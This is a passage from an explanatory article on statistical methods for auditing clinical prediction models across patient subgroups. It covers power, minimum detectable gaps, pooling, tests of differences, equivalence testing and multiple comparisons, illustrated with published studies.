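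Chen and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which works badly with so few failures. Each draw from the 31 men has a 28/31 chance of picking a success, so the probability that a resample contains no failures is (28/31)³¹, or about 4%, and its AUC cannot be calculated. Another 14% of resamples contain only one failure. If the true number of male failures was two, about 13% of resamples would contain none.

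The published intervals are also surprisingly narrow, at 0.675 to 0.967 for men and 0.741 to 0.939 for women. Newcombe's formula for the standard error of an AUC, often used to plan studies, gives margins of about ±0.24 for men and ±0.20 for women. The published intervals are only 50% to 60% as wide. The paper's table of correct and incorrect predictions also contains 16 failed operations, more than twice as many as took place, which is another reason to treat its performance figures with caution.

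To their credit, Chen and colleagues planned the subgroup analysis in advance, called it exploratory because there were so few failures, and warned that it could miss real differences. Readers who see only the two AUCs would not know this.

Perfect results can be just as unreliable. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* describes a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. Among 22 patients under 16, only two of whom were non-responders, its AUC was 1.000 and its sensitivity was 0%. The two non-responders had the highest scores in the group, but the model flagged neither because both scores were below the threshold. If scores follow bell curves, a model with a true AUC of 0.85 would have an AUC of 1.000 in about one in six samples of 2 cases and 20 non-cases. The researchers sensibly drew no firm conclusions about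 fairness.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a true gap of a given size. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a drop in sensitivity from 90% in one subgroup to 80% in another. With n cases in each, the observed gap has a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true sensitivities.

By the usual 5% standard, the gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps vary around the true one, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

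n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To detect a difference between 90% sensitivity in one subgroup and 80% in another, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 200 cases in each subgroup. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% requires nearly 700. If 5% of patients have the disease, the auditor needs about 4,000 patients per subgroup to detect the larger gap and about 14,000 to detect the smaller one. An auditor who makes several comparisons and adjusts the significance level for them needs even more patients.

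Few datasets include enough people with a rare genotype to meet these numbers. People with two copies of APOE ε4 made up 2.4% of the UK Biobank participants aged 60 and over. To find 4,000 of them, an auditor would need about 167,000 people, nearly all of the 171,105 in that sample. A smaller study would be enough only if the disease were much more common in this group, as dementia eventually is.

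Specificity is far easier to compare. The same 4,000 patients would include 3,800 non-cases, enough to detect a gap of about 2 percentage points. An audit can therefore measure false alarm rates precisely in every subgroup and still fail to detect large differences in the share of sick patients the model misses.

### The minimum detectable gap

Most auditors work with existing data, so they can't choose the sample size. They can instead calculate the minimum detectable gap, which is the smallest true performance gap that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. The table gives approximate values for a subgroup compared with an equally large one in which the model's sensitivity is 90%.

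| Cases in each subgroup | Patients in each subgroup at 5% prevalence | Minimum detectable drop in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 36 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 22 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 15 points |
| 200 | 4,000 | 10 points |
| 500 | 10,000 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4 points |

Adding patients to the larger subgroup does little to help detect a performance drop in the smaller one. With 50 cases in the smaller subgroup and 5,000 in the larger, the minimum detectable drop is still about 18 points.

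An audit should report the minimum detectable gap beside every comparison. A finding of "no significant difference between men and women" is more reassuring if the audit could have detected a gap of 4 points than if it could have detected only a gap of 36. In the trigeminal neuralgia study, Newcombe's formula gives a standard error of about 0.16 for the difference between the AUCs for men and women, so the minimum detectable gap is roughly 0.45. If the model's AUC had been 0.90 in one sex and 0.65 in the other, the study would probably have missed the difference.

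*KAISEN* reports the minimum detectable gap for every characteristic it audits. Its patients are simulated, so its results describe the audit method and not any real disease. The simulation created 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and divided them by 15 characteristics and three combinations of characteristics, which made 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest had 30. For age, the largest gap in sensitivity or false-positive rate averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. The minimum detectable gap for age was 33 points, so the audit had little chance of detecting an 11-point gap. For race combined with insurance, the smallest subgroup had three cases on average, and the minimum detectable gap was 102 points, which exceeds the maximum possible gap of 100 points.

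The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that the test is likely to detect, and it should not be used as a second significance threshold. With 200 cases in each subgroup, it is 10 points, but an observed gap of 7 points would already be significant. The auditor should calculate the minimum detectable gap from the case counts and a sensitivity chosen in advance, because power calculated from the observed gap adds no information beyond the p-value.

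When a subgroup is small, the verdict can depend on who has the burden of proof. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast an "optimist", who accepts a model unless the data show that it falls below a minimum standard in some group, with a "pessimist", who rejects it unless the data show that it meets the standard in every group. Suppose the standard is 80% sensitivity and a subgroup has 20 cases. With the simple intervals Himmelreich and colleagues use, the optimist would accept a model that found only 13 of the 20, and the pessimist would reject one that found 18. For a model whose misses can kill, the pessimist's rule is easier to defend, although small subgroups will often fail it simply for lack of data. (Showing that two subgroups perform about equally well is a different problem, which requires an equivalence test.)

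Some methods relax the standard for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize a rule that multiplies each group's performance gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit on this product is 0.01, the model passes for any group that makes up less than 1% of the population, however badly it performs there. The rule also discourages data collection, because a model that passes with few patients from a group can fail once the auditor adds more, even if its performance in that group hasn't changed.

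### Planning the sample size

Statisticians have good methods for deciding how many patients a validation study needs, but most are for the whole population. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that no single number suits every model, and instead calculate the sample size from the width of confidence interval that the researcher wants for each performance measure.

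Their example is a model that predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed that 43% would do so and that the AUC was 0.77. An interval 0.1 wide for the AUC required 347 patients, but a good estimate of calibration required 949, including 408 who deteriorated. The larger number becomes the target. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, added measures that depend on a threshold, including sensitivity and specificity. For sensitivity, the number of patients is

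N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence),

where SE is the target standard error. They suggest a 95% interval no more than 0.1 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.0255.

Neither paper sets a separate target for subgroups, but the formula applies equally well within a subgroup. For a sensitivity of 90%, it gives about 140 cases, or 2,800 patients at 5% prevalence. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of the clinic's patients, the study needs 28,000 people in total, unless it recruits extra patients from the subgroup. Even when two subgroups both meet this target, the smallest detectable gap between them is about 12 percentage points, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of both estimates. An auditor mainly interested in the gap should therefore base the sample size on the gap they want to detect.

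The covid-19 study had no subgroup target. If the rate of deterioration were the same as in the whole study, a subgroup with a tenth of the 949 patients would contain about 41 who deteriorated. At a threshold of 0.3, the model's expected sensitivity is 87%, and the interval in that subgroup would be about 21 percentage points wide. The interval for its AUC would be about 0.19 wide. Although the study is a good size for judging the model overall, a subgroup this small is much too small for judging it separately.

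Riley and colleagues also recommend calculating the expected interval widths before obtaining an existing dataset, and combining data from several hospitals or studies if the intervals would be too wide. This is probably the paper's most useful advice for audits, since the calculation takes minutes and can show that a planned genotype comparison would be too imprecise to be useful. The *pmvalsampsize* software does most of the calculation in R, Stata or Python. *powerROC* (2025) is a web tool for studies that estimate or compare AUCs, and *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* extends Riley's formulas for planners who are unsure what performance to assume.

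The work that deals most directly with subgroups is a paper on building models, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025). It shows how to calculate the uncertainty in each patient's predicted risk under a model developed from a given number of people. For a kidney-injury model developed from 795 patients, the 95% interval around a person's predicted risk would average 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. Having too few patients from a subgroup can therefore make the model's predictions unreliable for that subgroup, and it can also keep an audit from detecting the problem.

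*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls for researchers to check performance by sex and ethnic group, "especially when sample sizes are large enough". If studies reported the smallest performance gap they could detect between groups, readers could judge whether the samples were large enough.

### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

Audits often summarize their results as the gap between the best and worst subgroups. This figure is biased upward because chance usually raises the best subgroup's measured performance and lowers the worst's.

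Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of ten subgroups of 36 cases. The observed sensitivity in each subgroup will have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/36), or 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten observed sensitivities will be about 97% and the lowest about 82%, a gap of 15 points due to chance alone. If the auditor divides the same 360 cases into 20 subgroups of 18, the average gap grows to about 25 points.

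The bias also distorts comparisons between characteristics. With 36 cases in every subgroup and no true differences, the largest gap would average about 6 points between two sexes and about 13 points among six APOE genotypes. An auditor who ranked characteristics by their largest gap would conclude that genotype matters more than sex, only because there are more genotypes. Real genotype groups are very unequal in size, and the rarest ones would make the gap even larger.

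Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common summaries of subgroup differences, including the gap between best and worst, and found that all six exaggerate. They recommend using the variance between subgroups instead, because its bias is easy to remove. On average, the variance of the observed results equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so

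estimated true variance = observed variance − average squared standard error.

In the example with ten subgroups, the observed variance would average about 0.0025. Subtracting the average squared standard error, also 0.0025, leaves an estimated true variance of zero, which is correct. In a single audit the estimate can be negative, in which case Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

Ordinary bootstrapping makes the problem worse. The observed results already contain chance variation, and resampling the patients adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups averaging 50 people each, all with the same true performance. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, even with the correction above. When the groups did differ, the intervals with that correction contained the true variance only 60% to 68% of the time.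 Subtracting both sources of chance variation raised coverage to 93% to 95% when the groups differed and to over 99% when they were equal. On non-medical census data, the ordinary method showed clear differences in a model's sensitivity by age and race. With the full correction, those differences were no longer distinguishable from zero.

Picking out the highest result from a long list has the same effect. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) examined 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients, all chosen in advance, and scored each on how much two models' AUCs differed and how many of its patients died. Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest score, 0.307, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. Heart patients of all ages scored 0.193, with an interval from 0.163 to 0.223, and were the only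 subgroup with both a statistically clear result and adequate power. In simulations, the method also flagged very small subgroups too often.

Reporting only significant gaps causes a similar bias. With 50 cases in each of two subgroups and a measured sensitivity of 90% in one, the measured sensitivity in the other must be about 15 points lower for the gap to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by a factor of about three or more. The best remedy is to measure the worst subgroup again in new patients whose results were not used to select it.

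### Partial pooling

An auditor with a small subgroup can use the subgroup's own result, which is noisy, or assume that the model performs there as it does overall, which may be wrong. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each subgroup's result toward the overall result, and moves it furthest where the data are weakest. The basic formula is

pooled estimate = overall + w × (observed − overall), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

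Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across subgroups, and σ is the standard error of this subgroup's result.

Suppose overall sensitivity is 90% and the true subgroup values have a standard deviation of 5 points. In one subgroup the model finds 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. The variance due to chance is about 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.0045, so w, the weight given to the subgroup's own result, is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0045), or 0.36, and the pooled estimate is 83%. If the model had found 140 of 200 cases, the larger sample would raise w to 0.85 and bring the estimate closer to the subgroup's own result, at 73%.

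The pooled estimates are deliberately biased, but they vary less, so across many subgroups they are usually more accurate overall. In this example, the typical error for a subgroup with 20 cases would fall from 6.7 points to 4.0. The auditor has to estimate τ from the data, for example by using the corrected variance from Lum and colleagues. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, and it is closely related to the James-Stein estimator from the 1950s and 1960s.

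Simple pooling moves every subgroup toward the same average. If a model does worse in all older patients, however, the overall average is a poor guess for women over 80 who carry APOE ε4. A regression can make a better one by combining what the data show about women, about people over 80 and about carriers. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, developed a method of this kind. It chooses the regression coefficients that minimize

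Σ (predicted − observed)²/σ² + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients).

The first part adds up the squared errors over all subgroups, each divided by σ² so that precise results get more weight. The second part penalizes large coefficients. The regression has a coefficient for each age group, sex and race, and an extra one for each full combination. The extra coefficients let the regression reproduce every observed result exactly when λ is zero, while a very large λ gives every subgroup the same value. The method picks a λ in between by testing which value gives the best predictions on data it has set aside.

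Herlihy and colleagues compared methods of estimating subgroup performance using hospital records of patients with diabetes. They used a quarter of the data to build a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, and treated its performance on the other 73,988 admissions as the truth. They then drew 20 test samples of 5,000 admissions and checked how closely each method's estimates matched the true performance in 32 subgroups defined by age, sex and race. One sample had 2,689 women, 620 of them in the oldest age group, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half the subgroups had fewer than 25 patients.

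Structured regression was much more accurate than using each subgroup's own result, especially in subgroups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes and James-Stein did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from pooling rather than the regression. The main advantage of structured regression is that it comes with confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

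The study also tested the model-based metrics from 2021, which calculate performance from distributions fitted to the scores. These metrics use more of the data than counting does because they take into account how far each score is from the threshold, not only which side it is on. On the diabetes data, however, they were less accurate than the three pooling methods. The model-based intervals were the narrowest, but they missed the true value much more often than they should have.

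Even after pooling, there was too little data on sensitivity. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between subgroups in sensitivity or AUC, which they attribute to samples too small to support a conclusion rather than to equal performance.

### When pooling hides a bad subgroup

Partial pooling assumes that a subgroup resembles the others, or at least fits what its age, sex and genotype would predict, but an audit is partly meant to find subgroups that don't. In the earlier example, suppose the true sensitivity in the subgroup with 20 cases is 60%. The pooled estimate would average 79%, making the model look much better in that subgroup than it is. With 200 cases, the estimate would average 65%. Pooling is therefore most likely to hide poor performance in small subgroups, which are also where it improves estimates most on average.

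Structured regression has the same weakness when a model fails only in a combination of traits. If a model fails only in older women with two copies of ε4, its results in other women, older men and younger carriers will all look normal. The coefficient for the full combination could capture the failure, but with few cases the penalty will shrink it toward zero. The good coverage of the intervals doesn't rule this out. Herlihy and colleagues averaged coverage over all 32 subgroups, so the intervals can be right 95% of the time overall even if they are usually wrong in one unusual subgroup.

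Borrowing information from patients whose outcomes are unknown carries a similar risk. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method that uses several models' scores to estimate how likely each such patient is to have the outcome. In intensive-care data, it cut the error of subgroup estimates 5.3-fold by sex and 2.4-fold by age, compared with using only patients whose outcomes were known. However, the method assumes the same relationship between scores and outcomes in every subgroup. If the same scores mean a higher risk in women than in men, the method could hide that difference by averaging across the sexes, even though it is one of the faults an audit looks for.

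An auditor who pools results across subgroups should also publish the case counts and unpooled results, and check whether the pooled and unpooled estimates are compatible. For example, if the model finds 12 of 20 cases in a subgroup, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity there runs from 39% to 78%. A pooled estimate of 79% is outside that interval, so the auditor should collect more cases from the subgroup before relying on the pooled estimate.

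## Testing whether performance differs between subgroups

To find out whether a model performs differently in two subgroups, an auditor has to test the difference between them. A common shortcut is to test each subgroup separately and compare the results, which can mislead. Suppose a model is required to detect more than 80% of cases, and it flags 180 of 200 men with the disease and 36 of 40 women with it. The Wilson intervals are 85% to 93% for men and 77% to 96% for women, so only the men's result is significantly above 80%. Comparing the two results could suggest that the model works in men but not in women, although its measured sensitivity is 90% in both.

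In *Interaction revisited*, Altman and Bland (2003) give an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment cut the risk of fractures by 33% in women under 60 (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22). Altman and Bland tested the difference between the two effects and got a p-value of 0.2. This is not good evidence that the effect depends on age, even though the separate p-values make the treatment seem to work only in younger women.

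Comparing confidence intervals by eye can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a model flags 180 of 200 cases in one subgroup (90%) and 166 of 200 in another (83%). The 95% confidence intervals, 85% to 93% and 77% to 88%, overlap, yet the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04). Two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 3.92 times the standard error of either one, but a gap of 2.77 times is already significant at the 5% level. An auditor who waits for the intervals to separate is therefore using a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

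The correct calculation is short. If the two estimates have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, then

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and z = gap / SE of the gap.

The gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and its 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The formula requires two separate sets of patients, so Altman and Bland warn against using it to compare a subgroup with the whole group. An auditor who wants to know whether a model performs worse for women over 75 should compare them with all other patients.

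### Comparing two sensitivities or specificities

For two proportions p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ patients (cases for sensitivity, non-cases for specificity), the usual test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the proportion in both groups combined.

When errors are few, the normal approximation behind this test is poor, and Fisher's exact test is safer. It takes the total number of errors as given and calculates how often chance would divide them between the groups at least as unevenly as in the data. In the reconstructed counts from the acromegaly study, the gap in sensitivity between men and women (27 of 27 against 24 of 30) has a p-value of 0.014 by the z-test and 0.025 by Fisher's test. For the gap in specificity (25 of 30 against 49 of 51), the p-values are 0.049 and 0.09, so whether the gap counts as significant depends on the test. An auditor should therefore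 choose the test before seeing the results.

### Comparing two AUCs

The z-test for two AUCs has the same form. DeLong's method estimates the variance of each group's AUC from that group's patients alone, and the covariance between the AUCs is zero because no patient belongs to both groups (*Comparison of ROC Curves*, MedCalc statistical software manual).

"DeLong's test" usually refers to a paired test that compares two models' AUCs on the same patients. A patient who is hard to classify tends to lower both AUCs, so the two estimates are correlated. The test estimates their covariance and subtracts it when calculating the variance of the difference, which makes the comparison more precise. The paired test does not apply when comparing one model's AUC between men and women, because no man in the data corresponds to a particular woman.

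Users may not notice whether their software ran a paired or an unpaired test. In R, the same pROC command can run either, according to its manual page, *Compare two ROC curves*. If the user doesn't specify one, the program treats the data as paired when both curves have the same outcomes in the same order. When both AUCs equal 1, their variances are zero and the p-value is always 1, which the manual page describes as misleading. Two tiny subgroups with perfect results would therefore seem to show perfect agreement.

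A very high AUC in one small subgroup causes a milder version of this problem. In *Time-Dependent ECG-AI Prediction of Fatal Coronary Heart Disease*, Butler, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses ECGs and basic patient details. In their validation cohort of 2,305 patients, the AUC was 0.85 in men and 0.83 in women (p = 0.286). It was 0.96 in patients aged 18 to 29, significantly higher than in the other age groups, but only nine patients in that group died of heart disease. Butler and colleagues note that the group was very small, and the difference did not appear in their larger test set.

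Instead of using the z-test, an analyst can bootstrap the gap by resampling patients within each subgroup. Running a t-test on the two lists of bootstrap results is invalid because it treats each resample as an independent study, so an analyst could make almost any gap significant by running more resamples. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (Woo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this t-test, with 200 resamples, on a model that sorts small regions of mammograms, called patches, into normal and suspicious. The model detected 93.1% of suspicious patches from Black patients and 91.8% of those from White patients, and the t-test gave a p-value below 0.001. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for this 1.3-point gap, so the p-value should be about 0.15.

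### GRAD by genotype and sex

In the GRAD study, Parankusham and colleagues describe performance in the development cohort as "consistent" across APOE ε4 status, sex, age and cognitive status. The AUC was 0.921 (interval 0.851 to 0.979) in ε4 non-carriers and 0.817 (interval 0.624 to 0.978) in carriers. The paper does not report a test of this difference, but a reader can calculate one from these figures.

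A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. Dividing the interval widths by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.128/3.92 = 0.033 for non-carriers and 0.354/3.92 = 0.090 for carriers. The standard error of the gap is √(0.033² + 0.090²) = 0.096, so the gap of 0.104 has a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.29. The same calculation works for sex and cognitive status.

| Comparison | AUCs | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
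|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε4 non-carriers and carriers | 0.921 and 0.817 | 0.104 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Men and women | 0.940 and 0.865 | 0.075 | −0.06 to 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Dementia and mild cognitive impairment | 0.958 and 0.906 | 0.052 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.27 |

These intervals are approximate because the published ones are slightly asymmetric. Allowing for the asymmetry changes the genotype interval only a little, to between −0.07 and 0.31.

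None of the gaps is significant, but "consistent" is too strong for the genotype result. The data are compatible with equal performance and with an AUC nearly 0.3 lower in carriers, which would make the model close to useless for them. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 61 carriers, probably because few of them were free of amyloid. Parankusham and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the wide intervals in small groups reflect imprecision. They also call their comparisons by sex descriptive and not designed to show that the model performs equally well in men and women.

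The second cohort, with 1,644 people including 779 ε4 carriers and 990 women, could give a much clearer answer. Parankusham and colleagues call its subgroup results "similarly stable" and plot the AUCs, but do not give the values in the text. The overall AUC in this cohort has a standard error of about 0.009. If the two genotype groups contribute about equally to that precision, the confidence interval for the gap between them would extend only about 0.035 either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to distinguish a gap of 0.10 from no gap. However, the participants had no cognitive impairment, so the answer might not apply to patients in a memory clinic.

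### Comparing more than two groups

Three age groups allow three pairwise comparisons, and six genotypes allow 15, which increases the risk of false positives. A single test of whether performance varies at all avoids this. Cochran's Q is the standard one in meta-analysis, where it tests whether studies disagree by more than chance would explain. For K subgroups with results Y₁ to Y_K,

Q = Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² / SEₖ²,

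where Ȳ is the average result, weighted by 1/SEₖ². If the true values are equal, Q averages K − 1 and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With two subgroups, Q is simply z².

I² expresses the same result as a percentage:

I² = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative.

It estimates the share of the observed variation that reflects true differences. Lum and colleagues recommend a related measure for audits, the corrected variance, which *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces to a 1954 paper by Cochran.

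The mammography results illustrate both statistics. Across four age groups, the AUCs ranged from 0.970 to 0.977. The published intervals give a Q of 2.7 on 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.44) and an I² of zero. Across four categories of breast density, the AUCs ranged from 0.953 to 0.982, with a Q of about 28 (p < 0.001) and an I² of about 89%.

The estimated standard deviation of the true AUCs across the density categories is only about 0.01. I² is still 89% because the dataset is large enough to measure even small differences precisely. I² doesn't measure the size of the differences, so in a small audit it could be zero even if they were much larger.

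I² is especially unreliable with few subgroups. Suppose an audit has three age groups with equal standard errors. If the model performs equally well in all three, I² will still exceed 50% about 14% of the time. If the true variation is as large as the chance variation, so that I² should be 50%, it will be zero about 39% of the time, and Q will be significant in only 22% of audits. For a handful of subgroups, a plot of the estimates with their intervals is more informative than I².

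Q also ignores the order of the groups. If sensitivity falls steadily from the youngest to the oldest group, a test for trend is more likely than Q to detect the decline because it targets only that pattern.

### Modeling errors patient by patient

Older patients in a clinic may also be more often female or more often ε4 carriers, so comparing one characteristic at a time can't separate their effects. A regression can estimate them together. The auditor takes only the cases, records whether the model missed each one, and fits

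log-odds of a miss = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × female + b₃ × carrier.

Here b₂ describes how the odds of a miss differ between women and men of the same age and carrier status. A second regression, fitted only to non-cases, does the same for false alarms.

Combining missed cases and false positives into one regression of errors would be misleading. Suppose a model misses 20% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of non-cases at every age. Its overall error rate would be 6.5% in a younger group where 10% have the disease and 12.5% in an older group where half do. The regression would show errors increasing with age, even though sensitivity and specificity don't change.

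Woo and colleagues fitted separate regressions to 6,142 suspicious patches and 7,248 normal ones. Dense breast tissue was the clearest predictor of false alarms. The odds were 2.4 times as high in the third density category, and 3.9 times as high in the densest, as in the fattiest breasts. Neither age nor race was a significant predictor once the regression included density. The odds of missing a suspicious patch were 2.6 times as high when it showed architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue.

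Most of the differences by age and race had been significant before adjustment, and Woo and colleagues attribute the loss of significance to overlap between the patients' characteristics. The faulty t-tests are at least as likely to explain it. A valid test would have found no significant gap in misses between Black and White patients even before adjustment.

The study's risk ratios may also be wrong. For architectural distortion, Woo and colleagues report a risk ratio of 1.037 for a miss, but the model missed 19% of these patches and only 7% of suspicious patches overall. They appear to have converted the odds ratio using the rate of correct results instead of the rate of misses. With the miss rate, the risk ratio would be about 2.3.

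In a small audit, the model may miss no cases in one subgroup, as with the men in the acromegaly study. Ordinary logistic regression then can't give a finite odds ratio, and the auditor needs a penalized version such as Firth's. If patients contribute several images each, the standard errors also have to account for the correlation between images from the same patient. Woo and colleagues used 13,390 mammogram patches from 5,404 patients but do not describe such an adjustment in their regressions.

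A regression can also test several characteristics together. Herlihy and colleagues compared two regressions fitted to subgroup results from their diabetes data, one using only clinical features, such as earlier hospital visits, and one that also included age, sex and race. Adding these three characteristics significantly improved the fit for the false-positive rate, so the clinical features alone did not explain why that rate varied between groups.

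### Age as a curve

The regression above uses each patient's exact age, but it assumes that the log-odds of a miss change by the same amount with each year of age. Even with that assumption, it can reveal more than age groups do. Suppose a model misses 5% of cases at age 50 and the odds of a miss rise by 5% with each year of age. It would miss 12% at age 70 and 27% at age 90. If the cases were spread evenly between ages 50 and 90, an audit that split them at 65 would report miss rates of about 7% and 17%, which would hide the much higher rate among the oldest patients.

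A straight line cannot describe how sensitivity changes with age if the model performs worst in both the youngest and the oldest patients. The usual solution is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining short polynomial pieces at chosen ages called knots. Three to five knots are normally enough. The auditor can compare the spline with a regression that omits age to test whether sensitivity varies with age at all, and with the straight line to test whether the relationship is nonlinear.

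The auditor should choose the number of knots in advance and plot the curve with its confidence band. The band usually widens at the ends, where patients are few, so a sharp turn at age 92 may depend on two or three people. Reporting the estimated sensitivity at a few ages, such as 50, 65, 80 and 90, makes the curve easier to use.

AUC does not fit into this regression because it is calculated from pairs of patients rather than individual patients. An auditor can instead calculate it in a sliding window, for example among patients within five years of each age. Neighboring windows share most of their patients, so the curve looks smoother than it would if each window contained different patients.

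### Combinations of characteristics

A model may do slightly worse in women and in older patients, but much worse in older women. To test for this, the auditor adds an interaction term, such as age × female, to the regression. Herlihy and colleagues suggest the same comparison to check whether a combined group has problems beyond those its separate characteristics predict.

Whether age and sex appear to interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, an article on clinical trials, notes that yes-or-no outcomes complicate interaction tests because there are several ways to measure an effect. Suppose a model misses 5% of cases in younger men, 10% in younger women, 20% in older men and 30% in older women. The rate in older women is higher than the 25% predicted by adding the age and sex differences, but lower than the 35% predicted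 by multiplying the odds ratios. Ordinary logistic regression uses odds ratios. The number of extra missed cases matters more to patients, so an auditor should also calculate the difference in percentage points.

Interactions are also hard to detect. With equal numbers in all four groups and similar miss rates, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the gap between men and women, so detecting an interaction as large as that gap takes four times as many cases. Interactions among three characteristics are even harder to detect, and *Investigating Heterogeneity of Effects and Associations Using Interaction Terms* warns that they are very difficult to interpret. An audit should therefore test only a few combinations, chosen in advance for a clinical reason. The REMARK guideline similarly notes that subgroup differences are far more convincing when researchers predicted them.

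### Showing that two subgroups perform alike

A non-significant gap doesn't establish that two subgroups perform equally well, however many patients the audit has. *Signed Total Hip–Femoral Neck T-Score Discordance and Prevalent Proximal Femur Fracture*, a study of bone scans, words this carefully. After a non-significant interaction test, it claims "only the absence of detectable modification, not strict constancy," because the interval was too wide to rule out a modest difference.

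To claim that a model performs equivalently in two subgroups, the auditor needs an equivalence test. This requires a margin, the largest gap in performance that would be clinically acceptable. The test assumes that the gap is larger than the margin, rather than that there is no gap, and checks whether the data rule this out. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and declares the subgroups equivalent if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one in each direction, each at the 5% level.

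A non-inferiority test uses only one of those directions. It suits an auditor who wants to show that a model is not much worse in ε4 carriers and doesn't mind if it is better.

Choosing the margin is a medical judgment, and the auditor has to make it before seeing the results. The choice is easier for sensitivity than for AUC because a difference in sensitivity converts directly into a number of missed cases. A margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to 50 extra missed cases per 1,000 people with the disease in the worse-off group. That might be tolerable if a doctor will examine everyone again in six months, but not if a missed case means an untreated cancer. An AUC margin of 0.05 can't be converted directly because its effect on missed cases depends on the threshold.

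Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If sensitivity is truly 90% in both subgroups and the margin is 5 points, an audit needs about 620 cases in each subgroup to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Few subgroups are that large, even in big studies. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. The study compared AI with human readers within each subgroup and found no notable differences. But in one subgroup of 35 cases, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. With a 5-point margin, that result would not show non-inferiority.

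A statistically significant gap can still be small enough to accept. If sensitivity is 2 points lower in women, with a 90% interval from 1 to 3 points, the gap is statistically significant but well within a 5-point margin. The auditor should report both facts.

By this standard, GRAD's results by genotype in the development cohort do not justify the word "consistent". The 90% interval for the gap in AUC runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so the data would show equivalence only with a margin above 0.26, which no clinic would accept. Parankusham and colleagues apply the same standard elsewhere in the paper. When they compared people with complete blood results and people with some values filled in, the AUCs differed by 0.034, with an interval from −0.075 to 0.008, and they warned readers not to treat this as proof of equivalence. The gap between carriers and non-carriers is three times as large and estimated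 much less precisely.

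## How many comparisons produce false findings

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists, and most audits involve more than one test. Suppose an auditor compares a model's performance between two age groups, between men and women, and between APOE ε4 carriers and non-carriers. Testing each comparison for differences in AUC, and in sensitivity and specificity at two thresholds, takes 15 tests. If the model predicts two outcomes, such as amyloid now and dementia within five years, it takes 30. With three age groups and all six APOE genotypes, there would be 19 pairs of subgroups and 190 tests.

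The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If the model has no true gaps and the m tests are independent, each run at the 5% level, this rate is 1 − 0.95^m. That is 26% for 6 tests, 64% for 20 and 79% for 30.

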